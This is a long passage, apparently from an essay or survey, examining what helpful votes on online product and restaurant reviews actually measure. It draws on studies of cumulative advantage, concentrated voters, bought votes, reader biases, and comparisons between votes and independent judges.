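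The result changed when popularity also controlled what people could see. In another condition, each participant saw only the items that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same item, the computer recorded that item without asking. Let x be the worse item's share so far and c the chance that somebody offered both items picks it. Then

chance that the next recorded choice is the worse item = x² + 2x(1 − x)c

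The first term covers people who have no choice, and the second covers people who do. Their sum is larger than x whenever c is above 1/2. When everyone could see both items, an item with 93% of the votes needed 93% of the next choices to hold its share. Here it needs only a bare majority of the people who get to choose. In two of the seven cases, the worse item got that majority, with 53.6% and 55.1%, and its lead became permanent.

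Sorted lists fall between these extremes, because a reader can scroll down but often doesn't. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, asked people to pick the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. With the answers in random order, 52% picked the upper one. When a label falsely called it the most popular, 59% did. In their model a fraction p of people take the top answer whatever it is, and the rest choose on merit. If a fraction s of those who choose on merit prefer the worse answer, then while it is on top it receives

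p + (1 − p)s

of the votes, and it can stay there if this is more than half. Leaving aside people who guess at random, the 59% figure implies that p is about 0.18. The worse answer can then hold the top position as long as s is above 0.39, so the better one is sure to overtake it only if more than about 61% of careful readers prefer it. Without the label, p is about 0.04 and the threshold drops to about 52%.

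Good reviews can therefore rise when they are clearly better, readers still come across them, and many people vote. Product reviews differ most from the experiments in the number of voters. Van de Rijt's participants needed a few hundred choices between two items to undo a misleading early lead, whereas the average review at the retailers Askalidis and Malthouse studied had about one vote. Most review rankings depend on the first few votes, when luck matters most. In the urn with two equally good reviews, 83% of runs end 8 votes to 5 or more lopsided when they are that length. Only about 1% of longer runs reach 500 to 3, so that result is some evidence that the leader is better, though it is weaker evidence if the leader has been at the top of the page from the start.

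## Who casts the votes

A vote total doesn't show who voted. If two reviews have 50 helpful votes each, the votes may have come from 100 different people or from the same 50, and only the site's own records would show which. Sites rarely share those records. Most of the evidence on individual voters comes from a group of researchers around Yinan Yu and Warut Khern-am-nuai, who have worked with restaurant review data from Asia. Their findings may not apply to Amazon shoppers.

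### How few people cast most of the votes

Yu and colleagues studied 157,285 restaurant reviews from 2016, which had almost no unhelpful votes, and traced the votes to 27,213 people. The table groups these people by the kinds of votes they cast and shows what they had written before their first vote of that year.

| Votes cast | People | Reviews written | Characters per review | Photos per review |
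|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 22,865 | 7.0 | 265 | 3.1 |
| Unhelpful only | 2,857 | 4.7 | 263 | 2.3 |
| Both | 1,491 | 55.4 | 388 | 3.8 |

About 84% of the voters cast only helpful votes. The people who voted both ways were by far the most active reviewers, although the grouping exaggerates the contrast, because someone who votes only once can't be in that group. Yu and colleagues describe the unhelpful-only voters as much less engaged with the site than the helpful-only voters, but the gap looks small. The two groups differed by about two reviews per person, which is at the edge of statistical significance, and their reviews were almost the same length.

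Voters differ much more in how often they vote. Yu and colleagues followed 2,033 voters who also wrote reviews, month by month. They cast an average of 101 helpful votes a month, and the highest monthly count was 7,575, or about 250 a day.

The average understates how active the person behind a given vote was. If we pick one of these votes at random, heavy voters are more likely to turn up, in proportion to the votes they cast. The expected activity of the person we find is

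average + variance / average = 100.6 + 422.9² / 100.6 ≈ 1,880 votes in that month

where 422.9 is the standard deviation that Yu and colleagues report. On average, then, a vote from this group came from somebody who was casting about 60 a day.

These 2,033 people made up about 7% of the voters and, by a rough calculation, probably cast most of the site's helpful votes. Not everyone wrote or voted every month, so the study's regression on helpful votes covers 11,380 voter-months (one person in one month). At an average of 101 votes per voter-month, the group cast about 1.15 million helpful votes, whereas all the reviews together received about 940,000. This calculation relies on published averages and can't give an exact share, because the two figures don't cover the same votes. The count of votes received stops 30 days after each review appeared, while the count of votes sent seems to have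 no such limit, which would explain why the group's total is larger than the total for all reviews.

Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2021), in *Are Review Helpfulness Score and Review Unhelpfulness Score Two Sides of The Same Coin*, measured how concentrated votes were among 3,722 people who voted on reviews from June 2016. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone casts the same number of votes and close to 1 when one person casts nearly all of them. For helpful votes it was 0.93, the value that would result if 7% of the voters, or about 260 people, cast nearly all the votes in equal shares and the rest cast almost none. For unhelpful votes it was 0.45, since the people who cast them did so on just a few reviews each.

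The concentration of votes among enthusiasts matters less for a single total than for a collection of totals. If each person can vote only once per review, a total of 50 still represents 50 people. But a dataset of a million votes contains far fewer than a million independent opinions, because the same enthusiasts vote on many reviews. If they like long reviews with many photographs, their votes will favor such reviews throughout the dataset, and adding more reviews won't average out that bias.

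The voters were also few compared with the readers. *A Framework for Affinity-Based Personalized Review Recommendation* (2023) uses 2017 records from a Southeast Asian restaurant site with more than three million users, possibly the same one. The records cover 216,556 people who read, liked or commented on reviews that year. If it is the same site, the number of voters in 2016 was about one-eighth of that, and less than 1% of the total number of users.

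### Social ties and voting habits

People who cast many helpful votes also tended to receive many. In the monthly records that Yu and colleagues analysed, the number of helpful votes a person sent had a correlation of 0.79 with the number they had received the month before. This is partly because people who spend more time on the site both write and vote more, but some people may also be trading votes.

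To test whether people exchange helpful votes, Yu and colleagues paired each person who received helpful votes in a given month with a similar person who received none. The recipients sent 5.4 more helpful votes on average. They concluded that people did not reciprocate, because the difference was not statistically significant in any single month. That conclusion seems mistaken, because a single month has far less data than a year, and the difference over the whole year was highly significant (p < .001). In their regression, receiving twice as many votes in one month was also associated with sending about 13% more helpful votes in the next.

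Personal ties affect voting too. Yu, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Social Interactions and Peer Evaluations on Online Review Platforms*, found that people vote more for reviews by mutual followers than for those by nonfollowers. Socially active reviewers also received more helpful votes than less active ones, other things being equal. In *A Framework for Affinity-Based Personalized Review Recommendation*, similarity between reader and reviewer was among the most important predictors of whether the reader would like a review, comment on it or open it again within seven days. Liking is only one of those three actions, so this is weaker evidence about votes.

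*Helpful or Unhelpful* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest analysis of individual votes. They propose that people vote in ways that fit their own past activity on the site, their view of the context in which a review appears and their relationship with its writer. Voter-related factors affected helpfulness more than the characteristics of the review or the reviewer did. Studies that had only vote totals may therefore have mistaken the effects of voters for effects of the text. For example, if reviewers with many loyal followers also write long reviews, their followers' votes make length look more helpful than it is.

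Some of the gap between voter factors and text factors could arise because researchers can measure voter factors better. A site records exactly who follows whom, but a review's length and number of photographs capture only part of what makes it useful.

Habit also affects votes. In the conference paper *How Review Readers Cast Helpfulness Votes*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2021) reported that votes are vulnerable to confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) and the bandwagon effect (following earlier voters). They found the same for cognitive inertia, roughly the tendency to repeat one's earlier choices, and for "declining perfectionistic strivings", roughly a loosening of one's standards over time. They warn that even the helpfulness ratio may not reflect what consumers think of a review. In an extreme case of inertia, a reader votes yes on every review they open, so their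 votes show which reviews they saw but not which ones they preferred.

### What an unhelpful vote records

Many researchers treat unhelpful votes as the opposite of helpful ones and subtract them when measuring quality. If they were opposites, the features that attract helpful votes should also reduce unhelpful ones. The table shows Yu and colleagues' estimates as percentage differences between otherwise similar reviews.

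| Difference between reviews | Helpful votes | Unhelpful votes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 recorded reads instead of 6 | +26% | +59% |
| 1,000 characters instead of 500 | +14% | no clear effect |
| 10 photos instead of 5 | +23% | no clear effect |
| Writer of 200 earlier reviews instead of 100 | +23% | −11% |
| One star instead of four | no clear effect | +144% |

Unhelpful votes went above all to reviews that gave low ratings, and also to reviews that many people had read and those by less experienced reviewers. A restaurant's owner or admirers could well have cast some of the votes against one-star reviews, but there is no way to confirm this from the records. Short reviews with few photographs did not attract more unhelpful votes than long, well-illustrated ones, and the topic, tone and readability of the text had no clear effect.

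The null results are less certain than the effects that were found, because the dataset contains only about 3,100 unhelpful votes, or 0.02 per review. Khern-am-nuai and Yu found no clear effect of the star rating in the data for June 2016 alone, when 462 reviews had an unhelpful vote. That effect appeared only with a full year of data, and others might appear with more. Yu and colleagues also report that every feature affects helpful and unhelpful votes differently. The usual formula, applied to their published estimates, confirms this for photographs but not for length.

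Some unhelpful votes look like retaliation. When the unhelpful share of the votes a person received rose by ten percentage points, that person cast about 16% more unhelpful votes the following month. In a matched comparison like the one for helpful votes, people who received unhelpful votes cast 0.40 more of them than similar people who received none, and the difference was significant in every month of 2016. This is a large effect, since the 2,033 reviewers averaged only 0.24 unhelpful votes a month. The site hid voters' identities, so people who felt wronged could not be sure who was responsible and may have voted against others instead. However, the matched comparison covers votes sent and received in the same month, so some of these people may have cast unhelpful votes before they received any.

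If unhelpful votes partly reflect grudges and disagreement, a site loses less by removing them. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, compared reviews before and after a restaurant site disabled down votes. People then wrote fewer but higher-quality reviews, and long-standing reviewers cut back most. The researchers suggest that some reviewers found the change unfair, while those who carried on tried harder to stand out. A comparison around a single date can't rule out the effects of other changes at about the same time, and this one doesn't show whether the remaining helpful votes became a better guide to quality.

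### Votes that people buy or organise

Some votes don't reflect the voter's honest opinion of a review. Valve found an extreme case when it examined how people used the helpful buttons on Steam, its game shop. In bit-tech's *Valve tweaks Steam review system to block 'helpful bombing'* (2017), Valve's Alden Kroll explains that most of the 11 million people who had used the buttons rated a few reviews while deciding whether to buy a game. But a small number of accounts had each rated more than 10,000 reviews of a single game. They tended to vote the negative reviews up and the positive ones down, or the reverse, to change which reviews other people saw first.

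Valve responded by giving each vote less weight as an account rated more reviews of the same game. It also made the mix of positive and negative reviews on display match the mix among all reviews. If 80% of reviewers liked a game, eight of the first ten reviews shoppers saw would be positive, regardless of votes. This limits how far organised voters can change the general impression, though they can still influence which positive and negative reviews appear.

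Sellers on Amazon have a commercial reason to manipulate votes. Amazon (2024) described a lawsuit against AMZ Mastery, which it accused of selling fake reviews and fake helpful votes for them. Amazon added that reviews with more helpful votes appear higher on a product's page. This statement is firmer evidence that votes affect the order than the customer-service reply on its forum. A second lawsuit concerned Buyvotesforonlinecontest.com, which sold helpful votes and "Down Votes". The down votes were clicks on the "Report" button beside critical reviews, meant to get Amazon to remove them, so sellers can target criticism even without a "not helpful" button.

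Bought votes are cheap compared with bought reviews. ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews* covers a later suit over BuyAmzReviewsVotes.com, in which Amazon alleges that the defendants sold helpful votes in bulk. beBOLD News' *Amazon Exposes Paid Review Pricing in New Lawsuit*, a post on a marketing agency's blog, dates the suit to 2026 and lists advertised prices of $30 for a "verified" review and as little as $0.55 for a helpful vote. At that price, a hundred votes would cost $55. Since the average beauty review in Amazon's recent data has less than one vote, a small order could lift a review above nearly all the honest ones.

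Manipulated votes may come from real people. Kelly Warner Law's *Is There A Marketing Loophole When It Comes To Up-Voting Amazon Reviews?* describes promoters who recruited users to vote for favourable reviews, and notes that nothing next to the button suggested that voters had to have bought the product. Amazon says that it uses machine learning to detect manipulated helpful votes and bans those responsible. It has not published how many of these votes it catches, and the more than 250 million items it reported blocking in 2023 were suspected fake reviews.

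The law is less clear about votes than about reviews. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that bans trade in fake reviews and in fake signs of social media influence, such as bought followers and likes. A helpful vote rates a review, not a product, so it isn't a consumer review in the ordinary sense. It is uncertain whether a vote would count as a sign of social media influence. Amazon's cases don't settle the question, because they are private lawsuits in a Washington state court.

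### Shoppers who see fewer reviews

Shops now display AI-written summaries of their reviews, and AI assistants can read reviews for shoppers. People who stop at the summary don't see the helpful buttons beneath individual reviews. If these shoppers differ from those who read on, the pool of voters will change, but there are no public figures on how many votes have been lost or whose they were.

Efforts to stop bots from reading reviews have also affected human shoppers. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews after mistaking them for AI bots* (2026) reports that Amazon limited some customers to eight reviews per product and removed their sorting and filtering tools. The restrictions began in late 2025, and customers had to ask Amazon to lift them. Amazon calls the cases isolated and won't disclose how many people it restricted or what behaviour triggers the limit.

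Two of the affected shoppers said they usually study reviews closely, one to check low ratings for possible faults. If shoppers like them tend to be caught, the safeguards block some of the readers best able to find a good review far down the list. Restricted shoppers can vote only on the eight reviews that Amazon displays, which probably already have more votes than most.

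## What readers mean when they vote a review helpful

Even honest votes can mean different things, though the site counts them all the same way. Du, Rong and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Review Neighbors for Contextualized Helpfulness Prediction*, give the example of a review complaining that some headphones don't last the ten hours advertised. One shopper might vote for it because it prevented a bad purchase, while someone who owns the headphones might vote for it because they had the same problem. Another reader might enjoy how it is written, or think it should appear higher on the page.

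Amazon asked readers "Was this review helpful to you?" without defining "helpful". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense, in which a review helps somebody decide what to buy, from helpfulness "in the wild", which is whatever leads Amazon's users to vote yes. The two can differ. In a small experiment by Nakayama and Wan, votes on the critical review didn't fully match ratings of how much it helped people decide.

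Voters don't give reasons, so researchers have to infer them. They look for patterns in the votes that one motive would produce and another wouldn't.

### Votes for opinions close to the voter's own

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared four explanations for helpful votes, using the roughly one million Amazon book reviews that had at least ten votes. Readers might judge the text alone. They might favour reviews whose star rating is close to the book's average (the conformity hypothesis), or reviews close to their own opinion (the individual-bias hypothesis). Or harsh reviews might impress them. This "brilliant-but-cruel" hypothesis is named after a 1983 study in which the psychologist Teresa Amabile found that people thought negative reviewers more intelligent and expert than positive ones.

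The median helpfulness ratio fell steadily the further a review's rating was from the book's average, as conformity predicts. But a review more generous than the average generally did better than one harsher by the same amount. The brilliant-but-cruel hypothesis predicts the reverse, and conformity alone doesn't explain the difference.

The pattern also changed with how much reviewers disagreed about the book, which the researchers measured by the variance of its ratings (their average squared distance from the mean). Variance is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and reaches 4 when half the reviewers give one star and half give five. A book with three five-star reviews for every one-star review has a variance of 3. When the variance was very low, reviews that gave the average rating had the highest ratios. At moderate levels, reviews slightly above the average did best. At 3 or more,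 the curve had two humps, a higher one above the average and a lower one below it, with a dip in between. Conformity can't explain the dip, because reviews that give the average rating conform the most.

Individual bias can explain it. In the model that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues propose, a share p of the voters belong to a group that likes the book, and the rest belong to a group that doesn't. Opinions in each group cluster symmetrically around a centre. A voter says yes to a review if its rating is within a small distance of their own opinion, so the helpfulness ratio of a review with rating x is roughly proportional to

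h(x) = p × f(x) + (1 − p) × g(x)

where f and g are the curves showing how opinions are spread in the two groups. The researchers prove that h has a single peak when the two centres are close together and that a dip opens between them when they are far enough apart.

For example, suppose 60% of voters like a book and 40% don't, and each group's opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a star. If the two curves' centres are one star apart, h peaks about a quarter of a star above the overall average, because more voters like the book than don't. If the centres are two stars apart, a review that gives the average rating has about a third of the helpfulness ratio of one that matches the larger group, and less than half the ratio of one that matches the smaller group.

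The same patterns appeared on Amazon's British, German and Japanese sites, although the average helpfulness ratio ranged from 69% in Japan to 80% in Britain. The one exception was for divisive books on the Japanese site, where the hump below the average was higher than the one above it. In the model, this means the dissatisfied group was larger among Japanese voters. That may be true, but a suitable value of p will fit either shape, and the researchers had no independent measure of what voters thought of the books.

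The dip could also occur because, when a book divides its readers, a lukewarm review tells a shopper less than a clear case for or against it. *The Impact of Ambivalent Attitudes on the Helpfulness of Web-Based Reviews* cites two studies that found extreme ratings more helpful than neutral ones, though it also cites evidence that readers value reviews with both pros and cons.

### The same text with different ratings

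People who give unusual ratings may simply write worse reviews. To check this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found 8,313 pairs of reviews of different books in which at least 70% of the sentences were near-duplicates. In one pair, both reviews warned that a set of language-learning songs would cause a splitting headache. The review of the Chinese version had 26 helpful votes out of 30, and the review of the Korean version had 7 out of 11.

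If readers judge only the text, two copies of a review should have similar helpfulness ratios whatever their star ratings. The researchers grouped the pairs by how far each copy's rating was from its own book's average. The copy closer to the average had a significantly higher ratio in most of these groups, and a significantly lower one in none. When the two copies were equally far from the average but on opposite sides, any significant difference favoured the copy whose rating was above average.

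The duplicates rule out the idea that voters respond only to the text, but they don't show that people vote for opinions they share. The same words can be accurate about one book and wrong about another, and a shopper has some reason to distrust a review that most other buyers contradict. There were too few pairs to repeat the comparison at different levels of variance, where individual bias and conformity make different predictions. The evidence for individual bias over conformity therefore comes entirely from reviews with different texts.

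### Beliefs that come from the average rating

Many people who read reviews have never tried the product, so they can't compare the reviewer's experience with their own. Yin, Mitra and Zhang (2016), in *When Do Consumers Value Positive vs. Negative Reviews?*, argue that these readers form a first belief from the average rating on the product's page, then show confirmation bias by preferring reviews that fit that belief.

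Yin and colleagues followed the reviews of 505 popular apps in Apple's App Store in July and August 2013 and recorded new votes every day. Among reviews that received no new votes, each star of distance from the app's average lowered the odds of a helpful vote (the ratio of yes to no) by 24%. Among the roughly 8,000 new votes, each star lowered the odds by 38%, which would take a review from the two-month average of 76% helpful votes to about 66%. The drop was 28% in an analysis that also accounted for which reviews on a page attracted votes.

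The penalty was smaller for apps whose ratings were more spread out. In the estimates for the new votes, one star of distance from the average cuts the odds by about 42% when the standard deviation of the ratings is 1, and by about 23% when it is 1.5. At 2, the highest possible value, the penalty disappears. When disagreement was high among the book reviews, those with ratings away from the average did better than those at the average. The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

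Confirmation bias could also explain why researchers disagree about whether readers find praise or criticism more helpful. Readers found positive reviews more helpful for apps averaging four or five stars, and critical reviews more helpful for apps averaging one or two. For apps averaging three stars, a review's rating made no clear difference. Most products have high averages, so praise will usually look more helpful in a shop's data.

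The effect was weaker for apps with too few ratings for the store to display an average. This supports the idea that readers base their belief on the average, since readers who compared a review with their own experience wouldn't need an average. However, few of the votes were on reviews of these apps, which were probably newer or less popular than the rest.

Relying on the average isn't necessarily a bias. A shopper who knows that 5,000 people gave an app an average of 4.5 stars has good reason to doubt a single one-star review, especially if most of the ratings are similar. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the exact reasons for the pattern from voting records. Sengo Furtado and colleagues counted the votes each tablet review received in its first two weeks and found only partial support for confirmation bias.

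### Why outlying reviews can still have more votes

Yang, Fujisaki and Ueda (2023), in *Social influence makes outlier opinions in online reviews offer more helpful information*, reached the opposite conclusion from about 53 million Amazon reviews posted between 1996 and 2018. They gave each review a score for how unusual its rating was:

outlier degree = distance of the rating from the product's average / standard deviation of the product's ratings

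In all seven product categories studied, reviews with high outlier degrees had far more votes than those with low ones. The difference remained after controlling for each review's length, date, tone and place in the list, and for the number, average and spread of the product's ratings.

The studies probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. The work on books and apps used the proportion of votes that were helpful, whereas Yang and colleagues used the vote total. An outlying review that draws many extra votes can have a higher total but a lower proportion of helpful votes. Yin and colleagues found this pattern in the App Store, where outlying reviews were more likely to attract votes but less likely to attract positive ones, as Kuan and colleagues had found for DVDs and books on Amazon. The data behind the 2023 study recorded only one vote count per review, so it couldn't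 reveal a lower proportion.

The way Amazon displayed reviews may have added to the difference. When most ratings are four or five stars, only a critical review can be far from the average. Amazon's panel of "most helpful" reviews reserved a place for a critical review, and a popular product had few critical reviews that could fill it. Controlling for a review's rank in the list doesn't fully remove such advantages, because the data include only one rank per review, and ranks changed as votes came in. Du and colleagues criticise other studies for relying on such single snapshots.

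Product type explains little of the disagreement, since studies on both sides include reviews of Amazon books. How the studies chose reviews may matter more. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues kept only reviews with at least ten votes, while Yang and colleagues set no minimum.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers who disagree with the majority feel pressure to justify themselves and so write better reviews. In support of this, outlying reviews used less subjective language. The study's other two measures of quality were entropy, which is higher when a review uses a wider variety of words, and "conciseness", which is entropy divided by length. Both were about as high for reviews close to the average as for the most outlying ones, so they can't explain why the outlying ones got more votes. Conciseness is also higher for very short texts. A review of four different words scores 0.5,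 whereas one of 100 different words scores about 0.07.

In a simulation, readers who took quality into account reproduced the real distribution of votes better than readers who looked only at earlier votes. The correlation with the real distribution was 0.83 for books but only 0.10 for mobile phones. This is some evidence that quality affects votes, but it doesn't establish that outlying reviews get more votes because of their quality.

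### Votes meant to correct the order

A reader may also vote because a review's rank seems wrong. Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims (2014), in *Was this review helpful to you?*, found that Amazon reviews received more votes when they were ranked higher or lower than they deserved. Votes were more positive for reviews ranked too low and more negative for those ranked too high.

Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, describe this as evidence that people vote strategically. A strategic voter votes yes to move a review up the page and no to move it down. Such a person might vote against a good review because it is above a better one, but vote for the same review if it were at the bottom of the page. The vote therefore depends on the review's position as well as its text, and two equally good reviews can end up with different ratios because one started at the top and the other started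 lower down.

The order of votes can matter for similar reasons. Lee and colleagues consider two reviews that each have three yes votes and three no votes, where the first received its yes votes first and the second received its no votes first. They argue that voting against a clear majority is a harder decision and so deserves more weight. On that view, the second review is much better than the first, although both have 50% yes votes.

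Corrective votes work against cumulative advantage because they pull down reviews with an undeserved lead. Spool expected this self-correction from Amazon's "no" button.

Readers could produce the same pattern without caring about the order. A decent review looks better among poor ones than among excellent ones. Usefulness also depends on what somebody has already read, so the fifth review to mention the headphones' battery adds little, however well written it is. Du and colleagues trained a model to predict a review's helpfulness from its text and the reviews displayed next to it. The model outperformed existing ones on six kinds of products, and most of the benefit came from the closest neighbours. We would expect this if readers compare adjacent reviews, although the neighbours may also have helped by giving the model more information about the product.

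If readers compare reviews when they vote, their votes partly resemble preference labels. But they would be comparing each review with whatever else was on the page at the time, which the vote total doesn't record. Two reviews that a researcher later pairs may have received their votes alongside quite different reviews.

### Length, photographs and criticism

Reviews that are long, illustrated or critical often get more votes, either because they are more useful or because more people notice them. A feature that makes reviews more useful should raise the helpfulness ratio, while one that only attracts attention should leave it unchanged. But the ratio should also rise if readers merely take the feature as a sign of usefulness, so comparing ratios is better for detecting the effect of attention than for proving usefulness.

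Longer reviews tend to get more helpful votes, and not only because they attract more attention. Yin and colleagues estimated that in the App Store, a review twice as long had 12% to 14% higher odds of a helpful vote. Reading difficulty made no clear difference, which is slight evidence against the idea that people vote mainly for good writing. On the restaurant site that Yu and colleagues studied, longer reviews also did better for the same number of recorded reads.

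One likely reason is that longer reviews have room for explanations. *Information Types in Product Reviews* (2025) used a classifier to sort the sentences of about 1,000 Amazon reviews into 24 types, then used the results to separate helpful reviews from unhelpful ones. Opinions with reasons were considerably more important for this than opinions without them. Agreement alone wouldn't produce this difference, since a reader can agree with an opinion whether or not the reviewer explains it.

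Lee and colleagues point out that some readers may also trust a long review before reading it. People do vote on things they haven't read. Dev and colleagues mention research showing that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on.

The evidence on photographs is similar but weaker. At the restaurant site, photographs were also associated with more helpful votes for the same number of reads, so they seem to do more than get people to open a review. A picture of a dish is useful because it shows diners what they will get, but it is also pleasant to look at, and people who post many pictures may have more followers.

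Criticism seems to attract readers' votes more reliably than their approval. Negative reviews drew more votes in Kuan and colleagues' data, but in the App Store, criticism lowered the proportion of helpful votes unless the app had a poor average rating. Askalidis and Malthouse expected unprompted reviews, which were more critical, to get a higher proportion of helpful votes than prompted ones, but found that they did not.

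Other studies have found conflicting effects of tone. Sengo Furtado and colleagues cite research in which criticism was more helpful for "experience goods", such as restaurant meals, which people can judge only after buying them. Praise was more helpful for "search goods", whose features people can check beforehand. But another study they cite found that negative words made reviews more helpful for both kinds.

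Yin and colleagues instead suggest that readers favor reviews that confirm what they already believe about a product. Participants in laboratory experiments often see a review without the product's average rating, so they have no earlier belief to confirm, and they tend to find criticism more helpful. Shoppers see the average, which is usually high, so they tend to find positive reviews more helpful. An accurate warning about a fault could therefore be among the most useful reviews of a popular product and still have a poor helpfulness ratio.

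## Whether votes agree with the judgments of other readers

The most direct way to find out what votes measure is to ask people who haven't voted on the reviews to judge them, then compare their judgments with the votes. Few researchers have done this, and most did it only as part of building something else, such as a program that ranks reviews.

### Camera reviews judged a second time

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2007), in *Low-Quality Product Review Detection in Opinion Summarization*, collected 23,141 Amazon reviews of digital cameras and argued that three biases make votes a poor standard of quality. "Imbalance vote bias" is voters' tendency to rate reviews as helpful. Half of the reviews had a helpfulness ratio above 90%, and 9,100 had a ratio of 100%. "Winner circle bias" is cumulative advantage, in which reviews that already have many votes attract more. On cameras with at least 50 reviews,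 the top review averaged more than 250 votes and the next one about 140. "Early bird bias" is the advantage older reviews have because they have had more time to collect votes.

One example from Liu and colleagues is a review of a Canon camera that had 40 yes votes out of 40. It describes the camera only briefly and mostly explains how the reviewer fixed a common lens fault by tugging on the lens. Liu and colleagues consider the review overrated, and it probably is for someone choosing a camera. But owners with the same fault had good reason to vote for it. Voters and outside judges can therefore disagree because they are judging the review for different purposes.

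Liu and colleagues wanted a standard that didn't depend on votes, so they defined four grades by how much a review helps someone decide whether to buy. A "best" review is detailed and well supported enough to be the only one a shopper needs. A "good" review has less evidence, a "fair" one comments briefly on a few features, and a "bad" one is misleading or hardly discusses the product. Two hired annotators independently graded 4,909 reviews of 100 cameras and gave the same grade to 87% of them.

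The researchers then took pairs of reviews with different grades and checked whether the helpfulness ratios ranked them in the same order as the grades. The ratios ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

That figure is less precise than it looks because Liu and colleagues mention no minimum number of votes and don't explain how they counted ties. Without a minimum, a review with one yes vote out of one would rank above a review with 39 out of 40. If 39% of reviews have a ratio of 100%, about 15% of pairs are tied at 100%. The error rate among the remaining pairs would be about 35% if they counted those ties as errors, and about 53% if they counted them as correct.

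In a more convincing follow-up test, Liu and colleagues picked 100 pairs on which the votes and the annotators disagreed, and asked two more people, separately, which review was better. Neither judge had seen the definitions of the grades or the existing order. Each agreed with the annotators on 85 pairs and with the votes on 15. The annotators' grades therefore seem to match what other people consider a good review, at least for cameras.

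The follow-up also gives a rough limit on how often the votes could match one of the new judges. The votes and annotators ordered 55% of pairs the same way. If a judge agreed with them on all of those, the votes would match the judge on 62% of pairs (the 55% plus 15% of the other 45%), and the annotators would match on about 93%. Both figures are upper limits, because the judge would presumably have disagreed with some of the undisputed pairs.

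### Books, vitamins and single sentences

The result for books is similar. Tsur and Rappoport (2009), in *REVRANK*, built a program that ranks reviews by the important terms they contain, and tested it on Amazon reviews of five bestsellers. They made batches of six reviews of the same book, with two from the reviews with the best votes, two from the program's top-ranked reviews, and two chosen at random from outside the top group by votes. Three people ranked each batch from 6 (most helpful) to 1, after being told that a helpful review gives enough information for a rational decision about reading or buying the book.

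Over 120 reviews, those with the best votes did only slightly better than the random ones. The program's choices had an average rank of about 4.5. Since the ranks 1 to 6 average 3.5, the other two groups together must have averaged about 3. Tsur and Rappoport wanted their program to do well, but they had no obvious reason to favour random reviews over popular ones. They suggest that the random group included good reviews that had not yet collected many votes, as we would expect if early votes and position matter as much as the experiments on cumulative advantage suggest.

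One review in the test parodied Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, mocking its repetition of words like "flattening". On Amazon, 13 of 15 voters had marked it helpful. Two of the three evaluators ranked it last in its batch, since it tells a prospective reader very little. The voters may have enjoyed the joke or shared the reviewer's opinion of the book.

Votes can also match outside judgments of one review but differ widely from those of another. In the vitamin experiment by Nakayama and Wan, participants who saw no ratio found the critical review about as helpful as Amazon's voters had, but found the favourable one much less helpful than the voters did. The wording of the question also made some difference, as these participants rated the critical review slightly higher for helping them learn about the product than for helping them decide whether to buy it.

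The same two researchers also ran a survey that compared Amazon's displayed ratings with those of a simulated population of online shoppers. The differences were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large. Ratings also differed by gender, age, ethnicity, income and whether people shopped on mobile devices. These differences would cause selection bias if the voters are not a typical mix of these groups.

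*Identifying Helpful Sentences in Product Reviews* (Gamzu, Gonen and colleagues, 2021), a study from Amazon, asked crowd workers to rate how helpful single sentences were for deciding whether to buy a product. Half of the 1,000 sentences came from reviews with at least 50 helpful votes, and half from reviews with none. On a scale from 0 to 2, sentences from the popular reviews averaged 1.21 and the others 1.15. By a rough calculation from the reported p-value, a random sentence from the first group would be rated higher than one from the second only about 55% of the time.

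The popular reviews may still have been much better overall. They were almost ten times as long, so they contained far more helpful sentences, and a sentence out of context can't show how well a reviewer justifies an opinion. The result suggests that the votes reflected the amount of information in a review more than the quality of each sentence. Also, some of the reviews without votes probably had few readers.

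### Two indirect comparisons

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Analysis and Helpfulness Prediction of Text for Online Product Reviews*, found much better agreement, but they compared readers' scores with the predictions of models trained on votes rather than the votes themselves. Eight students read the text of 400 Amazon reviews and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers trained models to predict helpfulness ratios from the text of other reviews, all with at least five votes. The correlation between the students' average scores and the predictions of the model with the most features was 0.61 for books, 0.70 for outdoor goods, 0.77 for electronics and 0.80 for home goods.

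If both sets of scores follow bell curves, correlations of this size mean that the model orders 71% to 80% of pairs as the students did. Raw ratios matched the order given by Liu and colleagues' annotators for only about 55% of pairs. The products and judges differed, but a model also has an advantage over any single ratio because it learns from thousands of reviews, which averages out much of the randomness in individual votes. The votes therefore seem to contain a real but very noisy signal about what other readers find helpful.

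Part of that signal may be length. A model that used only simple counts, such as the number of words, sentences and exclamation marks, still reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.64. For books, the full model did little better. Yang and colleagues suspect that votes on book reviews depend more on personal taste than on the text.

Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026), in *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, had the data for a much larger direct test. They collected 28,900 reviews and their helpful votes from a shopping platform. They then took a sample of 400 reviews and asked 1,063 people to each read one, without its star rating, and rate its helpfulness on a five-point scale. They recruited the participants, native English speakers in the United States, through Prolific, a site for paid studies.

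The researchers did not report how closely the ratings matched the votes on the same reviews. They were studying whether a review is less helpful when a language model, GPT-4, wrongly guesses its star rating from the text. They ran similar regressions on votes and on ratings, and longer reviews were associated with greater helpfulness in both. Wrong guesses were associated with fewer votes for experience goods, such as mascara, but not for search goods, such as printers.

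The paper reports that the experiment showed the reverse, with a stronger effect for search goods. But that result covers only the part of the effect that comes from human readers also misjudging the star rating. Adding the other published estimates gives a fall of about 0.26 points per star of error for experience goods and 0.06 for search goods. The votes and the ratings therefore agree that the effect is larger for experience goods. They could still disagree about most individual reviews, which is what matters when using votes as preference labels.

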